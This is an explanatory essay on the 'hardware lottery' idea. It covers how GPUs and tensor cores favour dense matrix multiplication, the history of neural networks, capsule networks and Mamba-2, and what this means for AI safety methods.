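# The hardware lottery and whether safety methods must fit GPUs and transformers

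## What is the hardware lottery, and what kind of computation do GPUs reward?

A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Sara Hooker, then at Google's Brain research team, introduced the term in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay that is part history and part position paper. Her main example is the match between neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, and the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built for video games and film graphics. Methods for making AI systems safe run on the same chips and software, which raises the question of whether their success also depends on how well they suit them.

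### Hooker's argument

Hooker observes that machine learning researchers mostly ignore hardware, even though it has often determined which of their ideas worked. Her explanation is largely economic. The first computers were single-purpose machines, so designing the program meant designing the machine. Then came general-purpose processors, and for decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. There was little reason to gamble on a specialized chip when the next generation of ordinary processors would soon overtake it. Developing a new chip also cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, which put it out of reach for people who wrote algorithms. Chip designers, software engineers and machine learning researchers grew into what she calls separate tribes, and machine learning researchers came to treat hardware as "a sunk cost to work around".

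An idea needs several things to go right at once, and a failed experiment can look the same whether the idea was bad or the hardware didn't suit it. Hooker's early example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable computer he designed in 1837 but never built, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough. In her account, engineers rediscovered its main concepts about a century later, when they had the tools to show that the concepts worked. Her main example is the neural network, whose core algorithms existed for decades before there were chips that could train large networks.

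Software can have the same effect. In a software lottery, the available languages, libraries or compilers determine which research idea wins. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, and AI students had to master at least one of them. Both handle logical expressions well, which suited symbolic AI because it represents knowledge as explicit facts and if-then rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to build in either language, and most researchers working on them used lower-level languages such as C++. According to Hooker, they had no clearly suitable language until Matlab in 1992, and the supply of shared software improved only in the 2000s. She argues that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the available tools so easily.

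The definition claims both that fit with the available machines helped an idea win and that the idea was not superior. Anyone can check the first claim by looking at what the machines did well. Checking the second requires a comparison with a world in which chip makers had built something else, which Hooker concedes is hard to model. Her evidence about present-day chips mostly concerns the difficulty of trying ideas that don't suit them. For example, she cites capsule networks, a vision architecture that ran reasonably on ordinary processors and badly on GPUs. Showing that an idea was hard to try doesn't show that the field judged it wrongly.

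On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms dominate, and manufacturers then build chips still more specialised for them. Rival ideas are then tested on hardware designed for the dominant algorithms. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg use this loop to argue against the view that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, succeeded on merit rather than luck. That view draws on the claim by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that the methods which gain most from added computation win in the end, as deep learning gained a great deal. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) treats the loop as a reason to design chips and algorithms together deliberately, since each shapes the other anyway.

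Both sides can be right about something, because scaling well is a real merit and which methods scale well depends partly on which chips are for sale. So it helps to know exactly what those chips do well.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the program computes each output by multiplying every input by its own weight, a number fixed by training, and adding the results. Each output uses a different set of weights, so the layer has 4,096 × 4,096 of them, about 16.8 million, which form a matrix. The program then applies a simple function to each output, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step, the whole chain of layers would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. The numbers a network computes while processing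 an input are called its activations.

In practice, the program processes many inputs at once. If these inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the layer's weights form a matrix W, nearly all of the layer's computation is the single matrix product Y = XW.

Training repeats one step a great many times. The program runs a batch of examples forward through every layer and scores the final output against the right answer; the score is the loss. It then works backward from the last layer to the first, computing how the loss would change with a small change in each number. If G holds those rates of change for a layer's outputs, the layer needs two more matrix products:

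- GWᵀ, the rates of change for the layer's inputs, which the program passes back to the layer before
- XᵀG, the rates of change for the layer's weights

Finally the program nudges every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Each backward product takes as much arithmetic as the forward one. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, therefore gives a rule of thumb of about 2 operations per weight per token going forward and 4 going back. A token is a word or a piece of a word. By this rule, training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²² operations.

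The transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of near-identical layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens:

1. The program multiplies the token vectors by three weight matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value.
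2. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of tokens.
3. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one.
4. The program multiplies those weights by the values, so that each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens.

Several such "heads" run side by side, and one more weight matrix combines their results. The feed-forward part of the layer then handles each token separately, using two weight matrices with a function such as ReLU between them. Each layer therefore has eight matrix products, counting the same product across all heads as one. The other operations are softmax, some additions, and normalisation, which rescales the vectors to keep their size steady.

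Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured one layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, while training it on NVIDIA's V100 GPU. Matrix products made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but took only 61% of the time. Softmax, normalisation and the element-by-element operations made up the other 0.2% of the arithmetic and took 39% of the time, roughly 320 times as long per operation as the matrix products. The chip is old and the software has improved since, so the 39% should not be read as a current figure, but the reason for the imbalance remains.

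*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer the ultimate winner of the GPU era because it turns all computation into matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication does account for nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic, but it takes up a smaller share of the running time. The paper also promotes a competing architecture, so its assessment of the transformer isn't impartial.

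### Why GPUs are fast at it

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of cores, each good at long and varied sequences of instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. Matrix multiplication suits this design well. Every entry of the output is a separate sum, so the units rarely have to wait for one another. Matrix multiplication also reuses its inputs. In a product of two n-by-n matrices, each input number takes part in n multiplications. This reuse matters because a GPU does arithmetic far faster than it fetches numbers from its main memory.

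The gain is easy to work out. Multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. Each of the n² outputs needs n multiplications and about n additions, so the job takes 2n³ operations, about 137 billion. The chip must read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² numbers. At two bytes each that comes to 6n² bytes, about 101 million. Dividing gives

2n³ / 6n² = n/3 ≈ 1,365 operations per byte moved.

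When a chip adds two vectors instead, each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so the chip moves six bytes for a single operation. That is about 0.17 operations per byte, however long the vectors are. NVIDIA's *Tensor Core Performance* slides give the same figure for the additions inside a neural network.

Whether 1,365 is high depends on the chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares an operation's arithmetic per byte with the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. The arithmetic units stay busy if the operation's figure is above the chip's ratio; otherwise they are often idle until data arrives. On NVIDIA's B200, a GPU on sale now, the ratio is about 281 for 16-bit numbers. The matrix product's figure is almost five times that ratio, and the vector addition's is about 1/1,700 of it.

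At peak speed, a B200 needs about 61 microseconds for the matrix product. Adding the same two matrices entry by entry takes 8,192 times less arithmetic, but the chip still has to move the same 101 million bytes, which alone takes about 13 microseconds. An algorithm designer who replaced the multiplication with the addition would therefore get less than a fivefold speed-up.

The number of operations a GPU performs per byte depends on the shape of the matrices as well as the type of operation. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which performs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 examples together. This falls to about one for a single example, because the chip has to fetch the whole weight matrix and uses each weight only once. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* notes that multiplying a matrix by a single vector always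 runs into the memory limit.

NVIDIA has also built hardware specifically for dense matrix multiplication. Since the Volta generation, which includes the V100, its GPUs have contained tensor cores, units that only multiply small blocks of numbers, such as 4 by 4, and add up the results. They process every entry in a block, including zeros, which is what "dense" means here. Work that programmers cannot express as matrix blocks runs on the ordinary cores, which are much slower. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100, the generation before the B200, list 67 trillion operations per second on the ordinary cores in 32-bit numbers and about 990 trillion on the tensor cores in 16-bit numbers. The figures for newer chips come from NVIDIA's page on its eight-GPU systems and, for the B200's memory, from NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026).

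| GPU | Ordinary cores, 32-bit (trillion operations/s) | Tensor cores, dense 16-bit (trillion operations/s) | Tensor ÷ ordinary | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Tensor operations per byte of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | about 990 | 15 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 | 75 | 2,250 | 30 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 130 | 4,000 | 31 | 22 | 182 |

NVIDIA's headline tensor speeds for the H100 and B200 are twice as high as the ones given here, because they assume matrices in which half the entries are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Comparing the tensor cores' 16-bit speed with the ordinary cores' 32-bit speed also overstates the tensor cores' advantage. In TF32, a reduced-precision format that stands in for 32-bit numbers, the H100's tensor cores reach about 495 trillion operations per second, still about seven times the speed of its ordinary cores.

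Even so, the gap between tensor cores and ordinary cores doubled in one generation, from the H100 to the B200. The training run of 6 × 10²² operations would take a single B200 about ten months on its tensor cores at peak speed, and about 25 years on its ordinary cores. A method that needs the ordinary cores for most of its arithmetic is therefore at a large disadvantage, in addition to any problems with memory.

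### The stack, and what "fit" means

To get this speed from the chip, someone has to write a kernel, a small program tuned to one kind of chip that performs one operation, or several fused together. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contains its kernels for matrix multiplication, which divide the output matrix into tiles, 256 by 128 entries for instance, and spread them over the chip. When a researcher writes a matrix product in PyTorch, a popular framework for neural networks, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, which picks a tile size automatically, so the researcher doesn't need to know about kernels or tiles.

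Computations that don't fit the standard shapes run less efficiently on GPUs. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a matrix slightly too big for its tiles makes the GPU do 1.5 times the arithmetic for 0.39% more useful work. An operation with no good kernel of its own has to run as a series of generic ones, each of which reads its input from memory and writes its output back. Experts can recover some of the lost speed. By fusing the small operations in a BERT layer and rearranging the data in memory, Ivanov and colleagues made training 1.30 times as fast as it was in general-purpose frameworks. But they were specialists in high-performance computing, working on one of the most widely used models of the day. A researcher with an unusual new idea and no such colleagues has to use the slower implementation.

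Chips and kernels are the bottom of what engineers call the stack, the whole set of things on which people build and run transformers:

- chips: GPUs, and rivals such as Google's TPUs, which also specialise in matrix multiplication
- kernels
- compilers, which translate a researcher's code into kernels and fuse operations where they can
- training frameworks such as PyTorch, which also derive the backward pass automatically
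- released models, whose trained weights anyone can download and build on
- serving programs, which run a finished model for its users

How well a method fits the stack depends on how much of the chip's peak speed it reaches and on how much standard software and how many trained models it can reuse. Engineers can measure the speed, and Ivanov and colleagues report that even Megatron, a carefully optimised program for training transformers, reaches only 30% of peak. Reuse has no simple measure, but it may matter more than speed for a small group, because a team that can start from a downloaded model skips those 6 × 10²² operations.

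A method can run fast on a GPU but have little existing work to reuse, or the reverse. A new architecture made entirely of large dense matrix products could run near the chip's best speed and still have no trained models to start from. A slow program that analyses the activations of a released model wastes most of the GPU's capacity, but few people mind because the model has already been trained. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg write that researchers respond by recasting their problems as chains of matrix products, which lets them immediately use decades of work on compilers and accelerators. They add that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be recast this way.

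### The question for safety research

AI safety research looks for ways to understand, check and constrain what AI systems do. Some of its methods consist of large dense matrix products and work on models that anyone can download. Others need zeros scattered irregularly through the weight matrices, numbers that standard programs throw away, or a network trained from scratch in an unusual way. To blame the hardware lottery for the neglect of a method, one must show that the method is underexplored, meaning that it gets less research effort than its expected value would justify, and that poor fit is the cause rather than, say, disappointing results. Safety research also faces a complication that Babbage did not, because the systems it most needs to check are themselves transformers running on GPUs. A method that cannot run at their scale has a real defect today, even if it would do well on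 a chip that nobody has built. Poor fit may therefore be a good reason to drop some methods, though for others it may only be an unlucky obstacle.

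## Did GPUs decide the fate of neural networks?

In Hooker's main example, the algorithms for neural networks came decades before suitable chips. She dates backpropagation, the backward pass of training, to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks followed in 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer weights than a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. By her count, researchers still took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. She attributes the gap "in large part" to incompatible hardware. CPUs fetch data through a narrow channel that matrix multiplication soon saturates.

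Some researchers were asking for parallel machines by the early 1980s, and several groups built them. In Hooker's account, those that became operational, including the Connection Machine of 1985 and Japan's fifth-generation computer project, mostly favoured logic programming in LISP and Prolog. The Connection Machine's maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran out. Hooker considers two later neural-network chips promising, an analog one from 1991 and HipNet-1 from 1998, but every revision required custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to cover the cost.

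Steinkraus, Buck and Simard agreed in their 2005 paper, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, writing that dedicated machine learning hardware "most often ends up in disaster". One of them had seen several such projects at first hand, and they described the hardware as expensive, unreliable, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. A graphics card, by contrast, cost $200–500, and gamers were already paying for the next generation.

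### From threefold to seventyfold speed-ups

Steinkraus and colleagues also recorded how they chose what to run on the GPU. They rejected support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and boosting because these needed too much memory access, and kept neural networks, which seemed "particularly well suited". This is a very direct record of a hardware lottery, since they chose the algorithm to suit the chip. However, Steinkraus's colleague Simard was hardly neutral, because two years earlier he and others had set a record in digit recognition with a convolutional network.

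GPUs sped up neural networks only slightly at first. With 1,000 hidden units (units between the input and the output), a GPU trained a network 3.3 times as fast as basic code on a Pentium 4 processor. Intel's tuned mathematics library made the same processor 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times as fast as the tuned code. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla et al., 2006) rewrote convolution as a matrix product, which gave a speed-up of 2.4 to 3.0 times on a CPU with a tuned library. Its GPU version reached 3.1 to 4.1 times.

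GPUs were also hard to program. Until 2007 a programmer had to express the algorithm as graphics operations. Steinkraus and colleagues stored their matrices as rectangles of pixels and computed with about twenty small programs meant for colouring triangles. Then NVIDIA released CUDA, a language similar to C for general computing on its GPUs. On Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg credit NVIDIA's Jensen Huang with making a specialised chip programmable, a gamble that succeeded years later. So what looks like a hardware lottery depended partly on what software was available.

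Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Their GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running a well-optimised library, with the largest gains on the largest layers. They cut training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The deep belief networks they found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. When they connected each unit only to a patch of the image, which breaks the work into many small matrix products, the speed-up fell to about tenfold.

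### Old algorithms on a new chip

Deep belief networks were a recent invention, so their progress could have come from the algorithm as much as from the GPU. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) came closer to isolating the GPU's effect by using an old method on new hardware. It used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In 2003 a plain network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 0.70%. The best published error rates, 0.40% and 0.39%, came from convolutional networks. The network that reached 0.39% also used unsupervised pre-training, a first round of training without labels.

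Researchers had reasons to doubt that deep plain networks would work. The gradients that backpropagation computes shrink exponentially with the number of layers, so the early layers barely learn. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether such networks just needed more training time. They trained five, with 2 to 9 hidden layers and up to 12.1 million weights. They used ordinary backpropagation, a traditional activation function and random starting weights, with no pre-training. A GTX 280 gaming card, the same model that Raina and colleagues had used, ran the training passes 40 times as fast as a CPU. The best network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%).

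That network took 114.5 hours to train. At a fortieth of the speed, it would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues add that CPU cores were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier, so the run would have taken over ten years on one of those cores. This is the best evidence for Hooker's claim, because it shows that an old algorithm had abilities that almost nobody could have discovered by experiment in the 1990s.

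The network beat the previous record by only four errors, and with counts this small, the difference could be due to chance. The more important result is that a plain network matched much more elaborate ones.

The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the hardware either. Before each pass through the training set, the program rotated, stretched and bent every digit, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues credit these deformations with letting a network of 12 million weights learn from 60,000 images without memorising them. The elastic deformations came from the 2003 work on convolutional networks. They suit handwriting unusually well because a slightly bent 7 is still a plausible handwritten 7.

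For the last few years of the delay, part of the obstacle was what researchers believed, not just the hardware they had. Networks of this kind got below 1% error in less than two hours on the GPU, which corresponds to roughly three days on a 2010 CPU. Anyone with a desktop computer could therefore have seen within days that deep plain networks were promising. Yet Cireşan and colleagues remark that there was no literature on training very large ones on MNIST, partly because such networks hadn't seemed to beat shallow ones.

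Hooker's statement that training networks with multiple layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible" is also too strong. Convolutional networks held the MNIST record in 2003, before the GPU work began. They reuse their weights, which made them small enough to train on CPUs. But CPUs couldn't train the large networks that were needed to persuade people outside digit recognition.

### AlexNet and the rival explanations

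The persuasive evidence came in 2012 from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with an annual competition to sort them into 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network now called AlexNet, which has 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in five to six days, using two GTX 580 gaming cards. A variant won the 2012 competition. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

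Cireşan and colleagues measured a 40-fold speed-up from GPUs, and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports a speed-up of more than 50-fold. At those rates, one CPU would have needed 13 to 20 months to train this network once. The estimate is rough because the chips and networks differ, but three people at a university could not have developed a network at that pace.

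Krizhevsky and colleagues also had other advantages over researchers in 1989, most importantly more labelled data. Until shortly before AlexNet, labelled image collections held tens of thousands of pictures. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million, but even that was too few for its 60 million weights, so they added shifted and mirrored copies, which enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048. They report that without the copies, overfitting (learning the training examples instead of the general pattern) would have forced them to use much smaller networks. Faster chips would have helped them little if they had had only a small fraction of the photographs.

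Better techniques mattered too. AlexNet used the ReLU activation function where older networks used smooth functions such as tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that this made training several times faster, and they write that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. ReLU is simple and needs no special hardware, so earlier researchers could have had this part of the speed-up. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off half the units in a layer at random at each training step so that no unit can depend on particular others. Dropout reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it was practical only for people with computation to spare.

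Initialisation, the choice of starting weights, explains less. AlexNet and Cireşan's networks all started from small random weights, though AlexNet also set some offsets to one to help its ReLUs early in training. None of them needed the layer-by-layer pre-training that many researchers had thought necessary.

The lead of 10.9 percentage points over the runner-up can't be divided among these causes, because they depend on each other too much. Some of the smaller changes have measured effects. Using a second GPU to double the filters in each convolutional layer cut the error by 1.2 points, and a method of rescaling activations cut it by another 1.2. Without ReLU, dropout, the labels or the GPUs, Krizhevsky and colleagues would have had to train a different network, probably a much smaller one. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, they name two things that deep networks had lacked in the 1980s,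 "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

Support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, were also serious competition. Cireşan and colleagues recall that more complex methods always seemed to beat plain networks on MNIST, and that the trend was towards increasingly complex support vector machines. A researcher in 2000 with a small dataset and one processor had good reason to follow that trend. Other researchers opposed neural networks on principle. According to the 2017 prologue, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A faster chip would not have answered that objection, though neural networks eventually overcame it by outperforming other methods by a large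 enough margin.

### Sixteen thousand CPU cores or twelve GPUs

A rich company could get around the problem by buying many CPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. One unit learned to detect faces with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The network also became sensitive to cat faces.

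Hooker writes that a paper published a year later solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. But in that paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) used three servers, each with four GPUs and two quad-core processors, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. Hooker's numbers seem to describe one server, with its two processors counted as two cores.

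Even after the correction, the two systems differed greatly in size, and the smaller one got the better result. Its best face detector reached 88.2% on a closely matched test. But Coates and colleagues repeated only some of the experiments by Le and colleagues, who had also adapted their network to recognise 22,000 ImageNet categories, with 15.8% accuracy. The GPU servers also had a much faster network between them than ordinary Ethernet, so the processors were not the only difference between the systems.

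Coates and colleagues also had to change the neural network. In the original design, each unit took input from a small window of the image, so most entries in the weight matrix were zero. Their first GPU code for this design reached 300 billion operations per second on a chip capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks that shared a window, which turned the computation into many small dense matrix products and raised the speed to 885 billion. The speed in this famous demonstration of GPUs therefore came partly from adjusting an existing idea to suit them.

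A later network, trained on 16 servers, had 11.2 billion weights, six times as many as the first, but performed worse. Its best units scored 86.5% on faces and 69.4% on cats, against 88.2% and 73.0% for the smaller network. AlexNet changed computer vision with about a thirtieth as many weights as that smaller network, but it was trained on labeled images.

### How much of the delay was hardware?

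Hooker's phrase "incompatible hardware" covers both having the wrong kind of chip and having too little computation of any kind. Only the first is a lottery, because a method that needs vastly more computation than its rivals will lose on every kind of chip until computation becomes cheap.

The speed-ups allow a rough estimate of how much the kind of chip mattered. Cireşan and colleagues write that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, a 40-fold jump equals five to eight years of ordinary progress. Hooker gives a slower rate for microprocessors, a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, at which the same jump equals sixteen years. If chip makers had sold something like a GPU from the beginning, with the same 40-fold lead, large networks might have become affordable five to sixteen years earlier, which is between a sixth and a half of the three-decade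 wait. The rest of the wait was for computing in general to get cheaper, for labelled data, for a few techniques, and for sceptics to change their minds.

Even this may overstate how much sooner AlexNet could have appeared. Researchers with an equally fast machine in 2000 would have had no ImageNet to train on. They might have collected the labels sooner, but they would still have needed millions of photographs to label.

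A harder problem is that Hooker chose this case knowing how it ended. Neural networks succeeded, so their earlier neglect looks like a mistake. Many other ideas presumably ran badly on the computers of 1990 too, and some of them would have failed on any machine. Without counting those ideas, one can't tell how often an idea that runs badly is still a good one.

Running well on GPUs did not guarantee a method's success either. Raina and colleagues used GPUs to speed up deep belief networks by as much as 72 times and sparse coding, another method for unlabelled data, by 5 to 15 times, but AlexNet used neither. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues rejected some methods because they needed too much memory access. Nobody knows how those methods would have done with twenty years of chips designed for them.

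## Does fit to the hardware still decide which architectures succeed?

Historians can ask what held neural networks back because neural networks eventually succeeded, but ideas that lost after GPUs took over have no later success to show their promise. Hooker's main modern example is the capsule network, an alternative to the convolutional network. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton described its best-known form in 2017.

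### What capsule networks compute

A capsule is a small group of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length stands for how likely it is that some part, such as a nose, is present in the image, and its direction encodes the part's position, tilt and size. Routing by agreement works out which parts belong to which whole. If capsule i in the lower layer outputs the vector uᵢ, the program does the following:

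1. For each capsule j in the layer above, it multiplies uᵢ by a weight matrix Wᵢⱼ. The result, ûᵢⱼ, is a prediction of capsule j's output: a nose at this angle suggests a face at that angle.
2. It uses softmax to turn a set of scores bᵢⱼ, which start at zero, into weights cᵢⱼ. The weights of each lower capsule sum to one.
3. For each higher capsule, it adds up the weighted predictions, sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ, and shrinks the sum to a vector vⱼ with the same direction and a length below one.
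4. It adds the dot product ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ to the score bᵢⱼ, so that predictions close to the consensus count for more in the next round.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4, typically three times, for every image. In the 2017 network for handwritten digits, each of the 1,152 lower capsules held 8 numbers and fed all 10 higher capsules, which held 16 numbers each, so step 1 used 11,520 separate 8-by-16 matrices. Even if a programmer joins the ten matrices that share an input into one 8-by-160 matrix, the chip does fewer than 8 operations per byte it moves with 16-bit numbers, however many images it processes together. A B200 needs about 281 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy.

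*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes an attempt to run a convolutional capsule network, which applies capsules at every position in an image. It ran reasonably efficiently on a CPU, but on GPUs and TPUs it matched none of the few hand-tuned kernels. Compilers that generate new kernels could handle only small fragments of code, and often produced slow ones. Even for an ordinary convolution, one compiler's kernel was still eight times slower than a hand-tuned one after an hour's search. The best option was to build capsules from operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

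Barham and Isard mostly blame software frameworks, which they say work well for the few computations someone has tuned for popular models and very poorly for anything else. Other work on capsules supports them. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, made training 2.2 times as fast on existing GPUs by using compiler-generated kernels. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) recasts the slow step as many small matrix multiplications whose results are then recombined. So software held capsules back at least as much as hardware did, although their low arithmetic per byte would have remained a problem even with better software.

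Capsule networks in their 2017 form probably would not have won even on better hardware. Sabour and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.25% on MNIST, compared with 0.39% for their convolutional baseline. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they needed to combine seven networks to reach an error rate of 10.6%, which they compared to the first results of convolutional networks on that dataset. These images were small enough for the GPUs of the day, so slow hardware doesn't directly explain the result. In 2019, Inyoung Paik, Taeyeong Kwak and Injung Kim tested five routing algorithms and found that they often did worse than setting the connection strengths uniformly or at random. This is evidence against routing, the step that made capsules awkward to run. Faster tools might have helped someone find a better routing algorithm, or might only have helped researchers discover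 these weaknesses sooner.

### Mamba-2 and the hybrids

The designers of Mamba changed their architecture to suit the chip. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is a state-space model: it replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba's summary has a fixed size, so its cost grows only in proportion to the length. For each channel, meaning one of the numbers in a token's vector, the program updates a state h of N numbers:

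hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's input at token t and yₜ is its output. Bₜ controls what the program writes into the state, Cₜ what it reads out, and Aₜ how fast old content fades. All three depend on the current token, so the network can learn to keep a name and forget a filler word. In Mamba, Aₜ is a diagonal matrix, so each of the N numbers can fade at its own rate. Gu and Dao wrote a fused kernel that keeps the state in the chip's fastest memory, but the updates are entry-by-entry multiplications and additions, which run on the ordinary cores.

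In Mamba-2, published in 2024, Dao and Gu made all the diagonal entries of Aₜ equal, so a single number aₜ sets how fast the whole state fades. Writing the output as a sum over the current and earlier tokens shows what they gained:

yₜ = Σₛ≤ₜ (aₛ₊₁ ⋯ aₜ)(CₜᵀBₛ)xₛ

Because every number in the state fades at the same rate, the fading factor sits outside the dot product CₜᵀBₛ. The program can then compute all the dot products together as one matrix product, multiply the result entry by entry by a table L of fading factors, and multiply by the inputs:

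Y = (L ∘ CBᵀ)X

This is attention without the softmax, with C as the queries, B as the keys and X as the values. X is a matrix because the channels in a group, called a head, share the same a, B and C. If each number in the state faded at its own rate, the program would need N different tables, and the single product would no longer work. If the program used this form on a whole text, the amount of computation would again grow with the square of the text's length, so it cuts the text into chunks, uses the matrix form within each one, and passes the state from each chunk to the next.

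Dao and Gu reported that the new layer ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's. They could also use much larger states, with 64 to 256 numbers per channel instead of Mamba's 16. These gains required a restriction that stops a head from retaining one feature of the text while another fades, though two heads can still do so between them. Dao and Gu considered the loss of expressive power slight, and Mamba-2 did at least as well as Mamba in their language tests. Those tests don't isolate the effect of the restriction, because Mamba-2 also had larger states, which helped.

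A state of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so most developers who use such layers keep some full attention. Commercial hybrids available by the end of 2025 included Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which all combined a few attention layers with a larger number of Mamba-2 or similar layers. It is hard to tell how far hybrids have spread among the leading closed models in 2026, since their developers publish little about the architectures.

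A small experiment from May 2026 shows how much an architecture's speed advantage can depend on the chip. In *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a hybrid model that has 2.08 billion weights and uses 0.61 billion of them per token. Some of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a descendant of Mamba-2. On an RTX 3090 gaming card, the hybrid processed prompts faster than an ordinary transformer with 1.31 billion weights once the prompts exceeded 5,000 to 6,000 tokens. On three data-centre GPUs, it overtook the transformer only at prompt lengths somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

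The hybrid also made worse predictions than the transformer, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.04 against 15.03, and took 102 hours to train against 53. It did beat a transformer with 0.71 billion weights, which scored 18.53 after 44.5 hours. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained each model once, at a small scale and with their own software, so the experiment is weak evidence about the hybrids that large companies sell. But a researcher with only a gaming card and one with only an H100 could have drawn opposite conclusions about the hybrid's speed on a 20,000-token prompt.

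### Moving code between chips

A researcher who suspects the chip is the problem can try another one, if the software allows it. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured how often the software does. They took 63 to 65 functions from each of three frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow and Google's JAX), made up of the most popular functions and a random sample of the rest. They ran each framework's own tests for those functions on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a Google TPU.

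On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. The TPU failure rate was similar, at 46%, among the twenty most-used functions. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips, 35 ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. A function that works out the sorted order of a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times longer. Two-dimensional convolution, which every vendor tunes, was only 1.5 times slower. The results were reversed for JAX, which Google designed together with its TPUs. On the TPU, 97% of JAX functions passed, and 56 of 61 ran faster than on the GPU.

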